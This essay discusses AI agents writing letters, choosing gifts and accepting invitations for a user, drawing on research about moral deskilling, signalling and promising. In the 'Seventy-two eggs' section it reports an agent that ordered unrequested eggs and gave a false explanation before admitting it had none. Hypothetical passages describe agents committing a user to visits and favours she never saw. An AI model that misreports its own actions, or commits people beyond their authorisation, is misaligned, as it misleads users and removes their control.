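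An adviser like this could help Ruth make her giving consistent with her values. If she says she cares equally about people everywhere but sends all her money to charities in her own town, it could point out the conflict. She might then change where she gives, or realise that she believes in special duties to her neighbours. Either way, she would understand her values better.

An AI could also leave a user with little to do once it had her principles. Lara and Deckers raise this problem in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), and propose an assistant that would mostly ask questions and leave the user to reach the answer herself. It would supply facts, ask what she means by words such as "fair", test whether her conclusions follow from her reasons, and help her carry out what she decides.

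The Turkish maths experiment gives some reason to prefer this approach, since hints avoided the harm that ready answers did. But students given hints did no better than those who had no AI. And people who don't know what to do about a friend may have less patience for questions than students in a classroom. Landes, Francis and Everett found that a bare recommendation can sway people about as much as one with good reasons, so a user who wants a quick answer might switch to an assistant that gives one.

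Brian Patrick Green (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, suggests that AI could train moral attention by filtering out distractions and highlighting ethical issues. But the colonoscopy system in the Norwegian trial also highlighted what mattered, and its benefit didn't last. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while it was on, but no significant improvement remained once it was removed. Highlighting ethical issues may likewise help people notice them without teaching them to do so unaided.

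The evidence that AI can help people express empathy is better. In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support* (2023), Sharma, Lin, Miner and colleagues studied 300 volunteers on a support platform and gave a randomly chosen group an AI tool that suggested changes to their replies. Replies written with the tool scored about 20% higher for empathy. Among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support, the increase was about 39%.

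Those volunteers had the tool in front of them, so the trial doesn't show that they learned anything. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring skill. In the experiment, people practised comforting a chatbot that played someone with troubles at home or at work. Those who got brief personal feedback from an AI coach followed accepted norms of empathic communication more closely than those who watched a training video or had no training. The researchers also found that people often felt empathy but failed to express it.

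If that is common, many people would gain more from a coach than they would lose. Ruth may already care about her friend and understand what she is going through, but not know how to say so. But these gains came in short written exchanges, and nobody knows whether they last for months or help in a conversation with a real friend.

Other people know what they ought to say but never get round to saying it. Someone with depression or ADHD may think of a grieving friend every day for a month and by then be too ashamed to write. An agent that breaks the task into steps, or asks each evening whether she has called, could help her do what she has already judged right. On Vallor's account, a person who doesn't reliably act on her moral knowledge falls short of virtue. If reminders help her call friends she used to neglect, she probably gets more moral practice than before.

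### What people do with the time they save

If Danaher is right that assistants free people's attention for more important things, delegating errands could leave more room for moral practice. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest treating practical judgment as a finite resource, though they focus mainly on soldiers.

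Psychologists used to think that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, but Margondai and colleagues note that this hasn't replicated reliably. The argument doesn't depend on this idea, because people's time is limited either way.

Ruth might not spend the time she saves on her friend. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) questions whether automation will keep creating richer kinds of work, as it often has in the past, and the same doubt applies at home. If the agent saves Ruth three hours a week and she spends them on her phone, she has lost some practice without gaining any. To learn whether this happens, researchers would have to study what people do with the time they save, not just how much they save.

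In his comparison with airline pilots, Green says that autopilots could handle a whole flight, but airlines and pilots use them for the uneventful parts and leave take-off and landing to the pilots, so that pilots stay good at what takes the most skill. Ruth could divide her work in the same way, letting her agent handle routine replies and dealing with the difficult ones herself.

Staying in practice may be harder in private life than in aviation. Pilots take off and land on every flight, but most people rarely have to comfort a bereaved friend. If Ruth handles only the hard cases, she may get too little practice to handle them well. People may learn to handle hard cases through small ones, such as asking a colleague how his mother's operation went. That is a reason to write more of the easy messages oneself than efficiency would suggest, but nobody has tested whether this works.

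### Why willpower may not be enough

A careful person could use her agent as a coach, ask it to question her, and write her own letters. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, thinks few people will keep this up. She borrows the phrase "virtuous superheroes" for those who could, and argues that the rest of us develop our abilities in response to what our surroundings encourage us to do.

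She calls surroundings that rarely prompt people to use an ability "capacity-hostile". An AI assistant that is always available and always offers to do more can help create such surroundings. A good human mentor steps back as the learner improves, but an assistant built to be helpful may keep giving advice for as long as anyone asks. Its user can end up following plans instead of forming them. If a plan fails, the user can blame the assistant and so miss a chance to learn from the failure.

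Ferdman accepts that letting an assistant organise the day is harmless if it leaves people free to use their abilities elsewhere. She is concerned about the combined effect when one assistant takes over planning, advice and much of a person's contact with others. She also argues that people learn to value an ability by practising it alongside others who value it. A teenager whose friends all send AI-written apologies, for example, may not see why she should learn to write her own.

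The pilots illustrate her point. Their profession has settled which parts of the flight they handle themselves, so they don't have to resist the autopilot by willpower alone. Ruth has no such rule, so she has to decide again each time the agent offers to reply. The students in Turkey were in a similar position. They could have asked the ordinary chatbot for hints, but students did better in the exam with a chatbot designed to give hints.

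Ferdman wants designers to build assistants that help people become independent planners and encourage them to spend time with others. Her diagnosis of a structural problem is plausible, but it depends on the claim that people lose moral ability when they have fewer occasions to use it.

An old objection is that people have always feared new tools would weaken their minds. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from earlier tools in three ways: it can take over judgment itself, companies often design it to keep people using it, and it adapts to each user. These are good reasons to study AI separately from writing and calculators, but they don't show that the fear is right this time.

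### A trial that could settle the matter

A decisive trial would randomly assign people who don't yet use an agent to one of four groups for a year.

| Group | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| **Full delegation** | Writes and sends personal messages, answers invitations, chooses gifts and donations | Sets general instructions |
| **Errands only** | Books, pays, compares prices and files receipts | Makes the morally weighty choices |
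| **Coach** | Asks questions and gives feedback, but never drafts or decides | Makes the choices and carries them out |
| **No agent** | Nothing | Everything |

Comparing full delegation with no agent would test Vallor's prediction. The errands group would test whether freeing up attention helps, and the coaching group would test the idea behind Socratic assistants. Researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped following the rules, because the people with the most moral skill might be the ones who find full delegation uncomfortable and stop.

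All four groups would take the same tests without AI at the start, after six months and after a year. To test noticing, researchers could give people a set of ordinary messages, one of which hints that the sender is in trouble, and see who notices the hint without being told to look. To test judgment, they could ask people what they would do in an unfamiliar case and then in a similar one with an important detail changed. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in would score how well that person dealt with the change, whatever verdict they reached.

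Action is harder to test, because people may behave well when they know someone is watching. The researchers could have participants make small promises early in the trial and check weeks later whether they kept them. With everyone's consent, they could also ask friends and relatives whether the person had supported them when they needed it. An interviewer could ask participants to explain something they had recently done for someone else, to test whether they could still answer for it.

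The trial would need roughly 16 / 0.2² = 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Four groups would take 1,600 people, or 2,000 at the start if a fifth dropped out. Researchers would need a separate trial with teenagers to see whether agents stop people from developing moral skill in the first place.

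After a year, the researchers would take the agents away and test everyone again three months later. If the full-delegation group had got worse and then recovered, that would fit the explanation Pedersen and colleagues give for the colonoscopy results, and an occasional month without an agent might be enough to protect people. If the group was still behind, Vallor's fear would have its first direct support. If it never fell behind, despite making far fewer moral choices for a year, either people get enough practice elsewhere or moral skill needs less practice than she thinks.

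## What is lost when an agent picks the gift or writes the reply?

Even if delegation never weakens Ruth's moral skill, she can lose something right away by delegating a single letter or present. Her grieving friend may stop trusting that the letter shows care. Ruth may spend less time thinking about her friend or her sister. And the letter or the card may imply things about Ruth that aren't true. Any of these losses can happen without the others. The friend might be moved by a letter Ruth never thought about, or might dismiss one Ruth worked on for an hour after learning that software helped.

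### Why effort can show care

People can't see directly how much someone else cares, so they look for evidence in what that person does. A gesture is good evidence if people who care would make it and people who don't wouldn't bother. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) applies this idea, which economists call signalling theory, to written messages. A handwritten apology is more convincing than a text because it takes longer and is harder to fake.

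Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what happens when the effort disappears. Suppose Ruth's friend thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth cares about her. She thinks 90% of people who care would write a long letter after a death, and 20% of people who don't care would write one too. When Ruth's letter arrives, the friend's estimate should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

Now suppose everyone has an agent that can write an equally good letter for almost nothing, so that 95% of those who care send one, and so do 80% of those who don't. If the friend knows this and can't tell who wrote the letter, her estimate should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%. She learns much less from the same letter because it is now also sent by most people who don't care.

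The letter matters less between old friends. If the friend was already 95% sure that Ruth cared, a letter would raise that to about 99% in the first case and 96% in the second. Effort is most informative when people doubt the relationship, such as after a quarrel, when one of them is waiting for an apology.

Only some kinds of effort work as a signal. *Hug Reports* (2024), which describes a tool for thanking people who write free software, draws on earlier research to separate procedural effort from personal effort. People value personal effort, which makes the message feel special, but tend not to value procedural effort, such as finding out where to send the thanks. Ruth's agent can therefore look up the address and order the stamps without making her letter any less convincing. But if it chooses the words, it takes over the effort her friend is likely to value.

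### Love letters, apologies and computer code

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to wedding vows. Participants often thought worse of someone who used AI, most of all for tasks that express or maintain a relationship, such as love letters and apologies. They saw the user as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, and they thought less of the work itself.

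*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, reports that people judged AI users more harshly even when those users had finished the task themselves, been honest about using AI and given good reasons for it.

Using AI for only part of the work didn't remove the penalty either. Gonzales, in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, describes a best case in which the user asked AI only for ideas and feedback and said so. Participants still rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic if the task was a love letter, a vow or an apology. When the task was code or a recipe, they also thought the person had put in less effort, but didn't rate them as less moral or warm. People seem to mind saved effort mainly when they were relying on that effort to show that someone cared.

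Some kinds of help may do less harm than others. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar, tasks that still leave the sender to decide what to apologize for.

### Does using AI count against the sender?

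A reader could take AI help as a sign that the sender is cold, or could treat the message as weaker evidence that the sender is warm. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with messages from an imaginary friend called John. Some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message.

In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two, much like the calculation about Ruth's letter. An apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it, so readers thought a warm person and a cold person were about equally likely to send the labeled one.

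In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message from John | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| **Thanks** | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| **Boast** | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| **Blame** | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for apologies and thanks are large, at about 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations. The small rises for boasts and blame could be due to chance. These results favour the idea that AI help weakens the evidence a message provides, because if people simply disliked AI use, John should have seemed colder whatever he sent. Readers were fairly charitable about his motives. Of the 145 explanations they gave for why he had used AI, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the other person.

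Having AI write the whole message looks worse. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 people in the US to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you message from a close friend or a job application. Some learned that Alex had written every word, and others that AI had generated the whole email and Alex hadn't changed anything. The first group's impressions of Alex were 1.69 standard deviations more favorable, so a randomly chosen reader from that group would think better of him than one from the second about 88% of the time. One participant would have been hurt that Alex was "so lazy he used AI".

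Both results make sense if readers ask what sort of person would use AI in that way. Plenty of caring people need help with wording, so readers learn little about the sender from a label saying that AI helped with part of a message. But if few caring people would send a friend an AI-written thank-you message without editing it, learning that Alex did so is evidence that he isn't a caring person.

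These experiments asked people to judge invented characters from one message. Interviews about real relationships in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had different results. A few participants called AI help with personal communication a shortcut, but most saw it as a sign that the other person was making an effort. One participant, Kelly, learned that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. "My mom was working so hard to get closer to me," she said, and she almost cried.

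All the interviewees had used AI for this kind of advice themselves, so they were probably more sympathetic than most people. Still, Kelly's reaction fits the theory about effort. Her mother had gone to extra trouble, using AI to talk to her better rather than to get out of talking to her.

### If Ruth doesn't mention the agent

Most of these judgments depend on the recipient knowing about the AI, and in real life she usually won't. Zhu and Molnar told a third group nothing about how Alex had produced his email. That group judged him about as favorably as people who knew he had written it himself (the difference was 0.07 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance). Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

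A fourth group learned that either AI or Alex might have written the email. Their opinion of him was 0.43 standard deviations lower than that of people who knew he had written it. If they weighted each possibility by how likely they thought it was, they saw only about a 19% chance that AI had written the email. The data come from November 2024, and people may well be more suspicious now that agents can write and send messages on their own.

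More suspicion would hurt people who don't use AI. If readers thought any message had a 50% chance of being written by AI, then by the same averaging they would rate a person who wrote every word halfway between a human writer's rating and the much lower one for AI. This assumes people would still dislike AI-written messages as much as they do now, which they might not if everyone sent them.

Ruth could try to prove that she wrote a letter herself by including something only she would know, such as a joke the friend's father used to tell. This works less well if her agent can find the joke in ten years of her emails. A visit or a phone call would be more convincing, as long as the friend can tell it's Ruth.

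Whether Ruth tells her friend about the agent affects some of the losses but not others:

| What may be lost | If Ruth hides the agent's part | If Ruth is open about it |
|---|---|---|
| **The friend's trust** | Safe unless she finds out | Probably weaker at once |
| **Ruth's attention to her friend** | Lost if Ruth didn't think about her | Lost if Ruth didn't think about her |
| **The truth of what the letter implies** | Lost if her friend assumes Ruth wrote it | Safer, though particular sentences may still be false |

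Ruth therefore has a selfish reason to keep quiet. People who do may usually get away with it, but it can go badly when they are found out. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT to write his wedding vows.

If Ruth does disclose the agent's role, being specific should help. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that readers judged writers more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. Saying "I had help with the wording, but the story about your dad is mine" should therefore do less damage than saying only that AI was involved, although the work by Claessens and colleagues suggests it may still do some.

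### When the sister opens the parcel

A present differs from a letter because the recipient can enjoy the object whatever she thinks of the giver. Zhang and Epley (2012), in *Exaggerated, Mispredicted, and Misplaced*, tested how much the thought behind a present adds. They paired 336 visitors to a Chicago museum, some with a friend or relative and some with a stranger. One person in each pair chose a small gift for the other, such as a pack of cards or a keychain. The researchers told some givers to choose carefully and others that they could choose at random, and told each recipient which instructions the giver had followed.

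The researchers made a gift seem good by first showing everyone a much worse example, or bad by first showing a much better one. Recipients then rated their gratitude and appreciation from 0 to 10. When a friend or relative gave them a gift that seemed good, they were about equally grateful whether the giver had chosen carefully (7.07) or not (7.47). When the gift seemed bad, they were more grateful if the giver had chosen carefully (7.38) than if not (5.74). Between strangers, careful choice made no difference.

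Zhang and Epley think that recipients consider the giver's thoughts only when something prompts them to, such as an unexpectedly poor present from a friend. If Ruth's sister loves the scarf, she may not wonder how Ruth chose it. But if she hates it, she might forgive Ruth because Ruth chose it carefully. If an agent chose it, there may be no careful thought for her to appreciate.

Telling the sister about the agent could itself prompt her to consider how much thought went into the gift. In another of the experiments, people recalled a present they had received. When the researchers asked about gratitude first and the giver's thought second, the two answers were unrelated for presents people liked (a correlation of 0.01). When the question about thought came first, the correlation was 0.62. Each group had only about 20 people, so the figures are uncertain. But they suggest that a sister who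 would happily have worn the scarf without asking about it might enjoy it less after hearing that an agent picked it.

In *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, Ioku and Watamura (2026) studied AI gift recommendations with 567 participants. People were more likely to use them when choosing for a "hi-bye" friend, someone they know only well enough to greet, than for a close friend. But recipients were less grateful for a present that an AI recommended than for one that a person recommended, however close the friendship. Givers who use AI only for casual friends may therefore be wrong to think those friends won't mind.

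The comparison was with human advice, and asking a colleague for ideas can save Ruth as much thinking as asking an agent, so lost effort may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps people like the idea of two humans talking about what would please them.

Other evidence suggests that people object to outside help of any kind. In *What if I Use Help for This?* (Wei, Kang and Liu, 2023), 114 people in the US rated things that friends do for each other, such as choosing a birthday gift or recommending a film. The more an activity called for sincere effort, the less appropriate they found it for a friend to get help, whether from an AI or from strangers online. The correlation was weak (0.22), and average disapproval was only slightly higher for AI help (4.02 out of 7) than for human help (3.78).

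Givers also want different things from a present depending on who it is for. *Gift giving in the age of AI* (Fu, Dose and Dimitriu, 2024) reports five studies showing that closeness to the recipient significantly affects whether people use an AI gift tool. It attributes this to two aims givers have, showing what the relationship means to them and matching the recipient's tastes. Tools that conversed with the giver improved the match and made people more willing to use them, especially for close friends. In a conversation, the giver can contribute what she knows about the recipient, but an agent buying a scarf on a standing instruction never asks her to.

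### What the giver gets from choosing

Zhang and Epley's last experiment suggests that careful choosing does more for the giver than for the recipient. They paired 150 museum visitors with strangers and again told some givers to choose carefully and others at random. They also asked both people how close they felt to each other, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Giver chose carefully | Giver chose at random |
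|---|---|---|
| **Giver's closeness to the recipient** | 3.70 | 2.62 |
| **Recipient's closeness to the giver** | 3.31 | 3.41 |
| **Recipient's appreciation** | 7.22 | 7.39 |

The givers felt closer to a new acquaintance after thinking about which trinket she would like. The recipients felt no closer to the givers and were no more appreciative. Zhang and Epley suggest that givers feel closer because they take their own effort as a sign that they like the person, and because choosing a present makes them imagine the other person's point of view.

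If this also happens between people who know each other, Ruth could lose something by letting an agent choose, even if her sister loses nothing. They might not notice, because her sister would still like the scarf. But the evidence comes from strangers, studied only for the length of a museum visit. Zhang and Epley left out friends because they expected them to feel so close already that any increase would be hard to detect. Nobody has shown that someone who delegates a sister's birthday gifts for ten years ends up feeling more distant from her.

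*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that people felt less love for creative work they had made with AI help, and less connected to it, even after the researchers allowed for how much effort it had taken. If letter-writing is similar, Ruth might feel less attached to a letter that her agent drafted, even if she spent an hour editing it.

Using AI doesn't have to mean paying less attention, though. In *AI gift-giving, gossip surveillance and the tyranny of Spotify Wrapped towns*, newsletter writer Caitlin describes using a shopping bot to find a present for her grandmother, bedridden with Alzheimer's. The bot asked about hobbies, music and comforting objects. Caitlin remembered that her grandmother loved an animatronic dog, and the bot suggested a stuffed koala that plays a recorded message. When she tried it for people she knew less well, it suggested candle holders and chocolates.

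Caitlin searched less than she would have alone, but she had to think about her grandmother to answer the questions. An agent that already has the answers from her emails could find the same koala without her thinking about her grandmother at all.

### What the letter implies

Suppose Ruth's agent drafts a letter that begins, "I keep thinking about the evening your dad taught us to play cards." That evening happened, and the agent read about it in an old email. But if Ruth has forgotten it and sends the letter without reading it, the sentence is false, because she hasn't been thinking about that evening. A card reading "Saw this and thought of you" is also false if the agent bought the scarf on a standing instruction and Ruth has never seen it.

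This differs from the question of who wrote the words. People send printed sympathy cards without deceiving anyone, because everybody knows the sender didn't write the verse. If people came to expect AI-written letters, Ruth would no longer mislead her friend about who chose the wording, but she would still mislead her about the card game.

Ruth can sometimes repair this by reading the draft carefully. She might remember the evening, laugh, and spend the next hour thinking about her friend's father. The letter would then be nearly true, and she could change "I keep thinking" to "I was just thinking". She could also cut any sentence she doesn't mean. Some of the Claude users who regretted sending scripted messages might have avoided that regret this way. An agent could also offer on her behalf to come round on Sunday, so that the letter would commit her to something as well as describe her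 feelings.

If her sister asks how she found the scarf, Ruth can truthfully say she picked it from an agent's suggestions. If she feels she has to pretend she spent an afternoon in the shops, she has let her sister believe something false.

### When people would rather get what they asked for

This may seem to give too much weight to the giver's effort. Many people would rather have the toaster on their wedding list than a vase their cousin spent a week choosing. *The psychology of gift giving* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a study by Francesca Gino and Francis Flynn in which 90 people either made Amazon wish lists or chose presents for those who had. Recipients appreciated presents from their list more than surprises and found them more thoughtful and personal, though givers had expected no difference.

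Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2016) cite this among several findings that givers misjudge what recipients want. Givers also care more about how desirable a present is, while recipients care more about how easy it is to use. Close friends may be especially likely to ignore a list. In *Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive*, Ward and Broniarczyk found that close friends put showing their closeness ahead of the recipient's stated preferences.

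An agent that sticks to the list could therefore choose better than a loving sister. If Ruth tends to buy what she would like to wear herself, her sister has reason to prefer that Ruth delegate. This is a good argument for letting an agent find and order something the sister has asked for. Ruth loses little by it, since there wasn't much for her to choose.

Recipients still seem to care about the thought behind a gift. In Gino and Flynn's research, people appreciated requested presents partly because they thought the giver had been more considerate. They seem to have valued being listened to. *The thought that counts is the one we ignore* (Givi, Galak and Olivola, 2021) also concludes from 12 studies that the thought counts for recipients, and that givers worry too much about how their present compares with others. If Ruth remembers that her sister mentioned a green scarf in March, she has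 listened to her, but if the agent picked this up from a message Ruth had skimmed, her sister will thank Ruth for listening that Ruth didn't do.

Grieving friends don't usually write wish lists. They may say they want company, or to be left alone, and Ruth should take that seriously. But a friend who asks her for a letter is asking for something from Ruth herself, so an agent can't fulfill that request the way it can fulfill a request for a toaster.

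### When writing is hard

Effort is also an unfair measure of care. A fluent writer can produce a moving letter in ten minutes, while someone with dyslexia or writing in her third language may struggle all evening and send three stiff sentences. A reader who goes by the result will misjudge them both. With AI help, the struggling writer's letter might give her friend a truer idea of what she feels.

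This kind of help needn't reduce her attention to her friend, and it can make the letter more accurate. She could tell the agent what she remembers about the father, let it suggest wording, and reject anything that sounds nice but isn't what she means. Rejecting wording may be the hardest step, because a person who doubts her own writing may too readily believe the agent's wording is better.

The recipient may still think less of the letter. Participants in the research by Claessens and colleagues rated people lower for using AI, even when those people gave good reasons for it. But the participants were judging strangers. A friend who knows how hard someone finds writing has much more information to judge by, and may react more like Kelly did to her mother.

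Without AI help, some people would send no letter at all. Studies by Khadpe and colleagues and by Zhu and Molnar compared AI-assisted messages with the same messages written alone, so their results don't show whether a bereaved person would rather get a letter written with AI help or hear nothing. If the writer says he had help, his friend may give him less credit for the wording, but she will know that he wanted to write to her.

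## Can an agent make a promise or accept an obligation for someone?

If Ruth ends her letter of sympathy with "I'll come round on Sunday", her friend can expect her then and complain if she doesn't come. If her agent wrote and sent the letter while she was asleep, it is much less clear that she owes her friend a visit. The same doubt arises when the agent tells the neighbour she will help him move house.

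### What makes a promise binding

Ruth has a duty not to injure anyone, whether she likes it or not, but she owes the neighbour her Saturday only because somebody said yes. David Hume found it so mysterious that people could create obligations by an act of will that he compared it to transubstantiation (*Promises*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008).

Joseph Raz thought that promising is a power people have to change their own duties by acts intended to change them, and that they have this power because it is valuable to them. Someone who can commit herself has more control over her life, since others will make plans with her. Owens (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, explains what human interest promises serve by starting with the person who receives the promise. Someone whose friend promises her a lift home gains the right to require the friend to drive her. Owens thinks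 people often want that authority for its own sake, apart from wanting to know how they will get home.

On either version, Ruth has to mean to give the neighbour a claim on her Saturday. Liberman (2020) quotes Owens, who says people change an obligation by "intentionally communicating the intention of hereby so doing." Ruth intends no such thing while she sleeps, so an acceptance she neither saw nor provided for doesn't bind her. She could perhaps use the power in advance by telling the agent which invitations to accept, much as people sign a power of attorney. But if the power exists to give her more control over her life, as Raz holds, even advance instructions probably shouldn't bind her to commitments she had no idea she was making.

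T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the expectations they create. Slightly simplified, his principle says that Ruth must help if:

1. she voluntarily and intentionally led the neighbour to expect it;
2. she knows he wants to be sure of it;
3. she acted in order to assure him, and has good reason to think she succeeded;
4. all of this is out in the open, so that he knows what she intends and each knows that the other knows.

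The duty lapses if the neighbour releases Ruth or she has a special justification. An acceptance she never saw fails the first condition, even though Scanlon's theory is about expectations and the neighbour, who has read a friendly yes, is counting on her. Scanlon traces the duty to the wrong of unfair manipulation, and Ruth hasn't manipulated anyone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, and thinks that breaking it wrongs the other person only if he loses something by relying on it. Scanlon thinks it can wrong him even if he loses nothing. Ruth didn't make a promise in Thomson's sense either, because she never invited the neighbour to rely on her. Still, she connected an agent to her email and let it answer in her name, so the neighbour's mistake is partly her doing. People who carelessly lead someone to count on them owe that person something even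 if they promised nothing. Ruth should warn the neighbour at once, and if it is too late for a warning to help, she should find someone else to carry the boxes or go herself.

### How the law treats an agent's yes

In law, an agent is anyone who acts for another person, called the principal, with her consent and under her control. When an agent makes a deal within his authority, it binds the principal as if she had made it herself. In an example from Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the manager in charge of a whiskey bar's menu has implied authority to buy mocktail supplies for January, even if the owner never mentioned mocktails. She may also have apparent authority if a supplier reasonably believes that she can buy for the bar, and the owner may then have to pay for an order he had privately forbidden.

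Apparent authority protects the supplier, who can't know what the owner told the manager. Ruth's neighbour is in a similar position, because the reply came from her address and he can't see her agent's settings. Raz, Owens and Scanlon all look first at what Ruth intended, but in law it also matters what the other party could reasonably believe.

Software isn't a legal person, so US states have made rules for transactions it carries out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which purchases by an AI agent can be valid. New York is the exception, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, in *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they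 did.

A promise seems to need more than that. Stephen Darwall thinks that accepting an invitation can create an obligation without any explicit agreement, but he also holds that nobody can make a promise to someone who refuses it. If the neighbour's agent asks all his contacts for help, Ruth's agent says yes, and neither he nor Ruth ever looks at the messages, it is hard to see who has promised anything to whom, even though two businesses could form a contract that way.

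US law offers some relief for mistakes. A later Stanford Law School article in the same series describes a provision of the model law that lets people reverse some erroneous automated transactions. Its drafters were thinking of a customer who makes a mistake while using a seller's software, so the provision may not cover a mistake by the customer's own agent. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* allows a court to grant relief after an "electronic mistake" in a deal for computer information, such as a software licence.

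European law is less settled. Busch (2026) explains in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU consumer law assumes a human does the buying. Shoppers must "explicitly acknowledge" that they are agreeing to pay, usually by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for them. Some agents deal directly with a shop's software, with no button to press. EU consumer law also gives little guidance on whether the user, the agent's provider or the shop should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. A summary with the same title from CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, lists the validity of contracts made through AI agents among the things policymakers still have to clarify.

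The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would fill part of the gap. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, companies that offer such agents would have to make each user choose, at first use, whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds (such as those above a set price), or none. Users could change this choice at any time. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

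These rules are about contracts with businesses, so someone could choose to confirm every contract and still have an agent that accepts every invitation from her friends. The neighbour couldn't normally sue Ruth for staying at home, because he offered her nothing in return for her help and US courts don't usually treat such a favour as a contract.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, an investor called Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that his AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in his online basket. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and the agent answered, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

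The obligation to pay for the eggs fell on Smith, since software has no money. According to the agent's messages, Smith had checked out the basket himself. If so, he approved the purchase and would have a hard time arguing that he never made it. But the mistake was minor. A refund would leave both sides roughly where they started, and the shop wouldn't need to know whether he ever wanted eggs. Even without a refund, he could give most of them away.

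If Ruth's agent accepts the neighbour's invitation by mistake, she can't undo it by sending something back. She could pay a removal firm to move his boxes, and it might well do a better job, but he would still learn that she hadn't decided to give up her Saturday for him. Money would be even less use to the friend who expected her on Sunday, because no one else can make that visit for her.

An agent's mistaken commitment also does much of its harm to someone who only asked for help, whereas Smith ended up with the eggs after delegating his own shopping.

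### Three ways to accept the neighbour's invitation

Suppose the neighbour writes on Monday and gets the reply "Happy to help, see you at nine on Saturday." He tells his cousin not to come. Ruth had been keeping Saturday for her grieving friend but hadn't put it in her calendar, and she discovers the clash on Friday evening. What she owes the neighbour depends partly on how the reply came about.

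| How the reply came about | Is Ruth bound? | Why he may feel wronged | What she can honestly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A standing rule:** accept when a neighbour needs help and I'm free | Probably | He thought she had considered his request | "I'd told my agent to say yes to neighbours, and it didn't know about Saturday." |
| **Approval without reading** | Perhaps not by a promise, but she owes him for her carelessness | She had his request on her screen and didn't look | "I approved the reply without reading it." |
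| **Her own answer** | Yes | She is going back on her word | "I said I'd come, and I forgot about my friend." |

Under the standing rule, Ruth wanted neighbours to be able to count on her, so she arguably used Raz's power in a general form. Scanlon's conditions fit less well, because the neighbour assumes she knows about his move and she doesn't. The agent also accepted when she wasn't free, which she hadn't intended. But the neighbour couldn't have known this, and Ruth herself had left the visit out of her calendar. She should treat the acceptance as a promise, and miss the move only if her friend's need would excuse breaking one.

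In the second case, Ruth taps "send all" on six drafts, much as Smith checked out his basket. A signature usually binds people in law even if they haven't read the document. But Ruth's promise is defective as a promise, because she only meant to clear her inbox. She was more directly involved than under the standing rule but used less judgment, since she made the rule by thinking about what she owes her neighbours. The neighbour has more reason to be annoyed, and blaming the agent would be misleading because Ruth pressed the button herself.

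If Ruth had answered the neighbour herself, she would be bound on every account. She would also be less likely to be in trouble on Friday, because thinking about the request might have reminded her of her friend, and she could have offered the neighbour the afternoon instead. Even now she can ask him to release her. On Owens's view, he has authority over whether she comes, so he can give that authority up, and he may not mind if she arrives at one.

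In the first two cases, Ruth's position also depends on when she finds out. Under the legal doctrine of ratification, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and accepts it becomes bound by it. The American Arbitration Association has warned that this could bind companies to contracts their AI agents made outside the limits set for them, according to the news site Forkast. Something similar seems true of favours. If Ruth sees the reply on Tuesday and lets it stand, she is knowingly letting the neighbour count on her, and she can no longer use the agent's acceptance as an excuse. If she doesn't want to go, she should tell him that day, while his cousin is still free.

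### Secretaries and calendars

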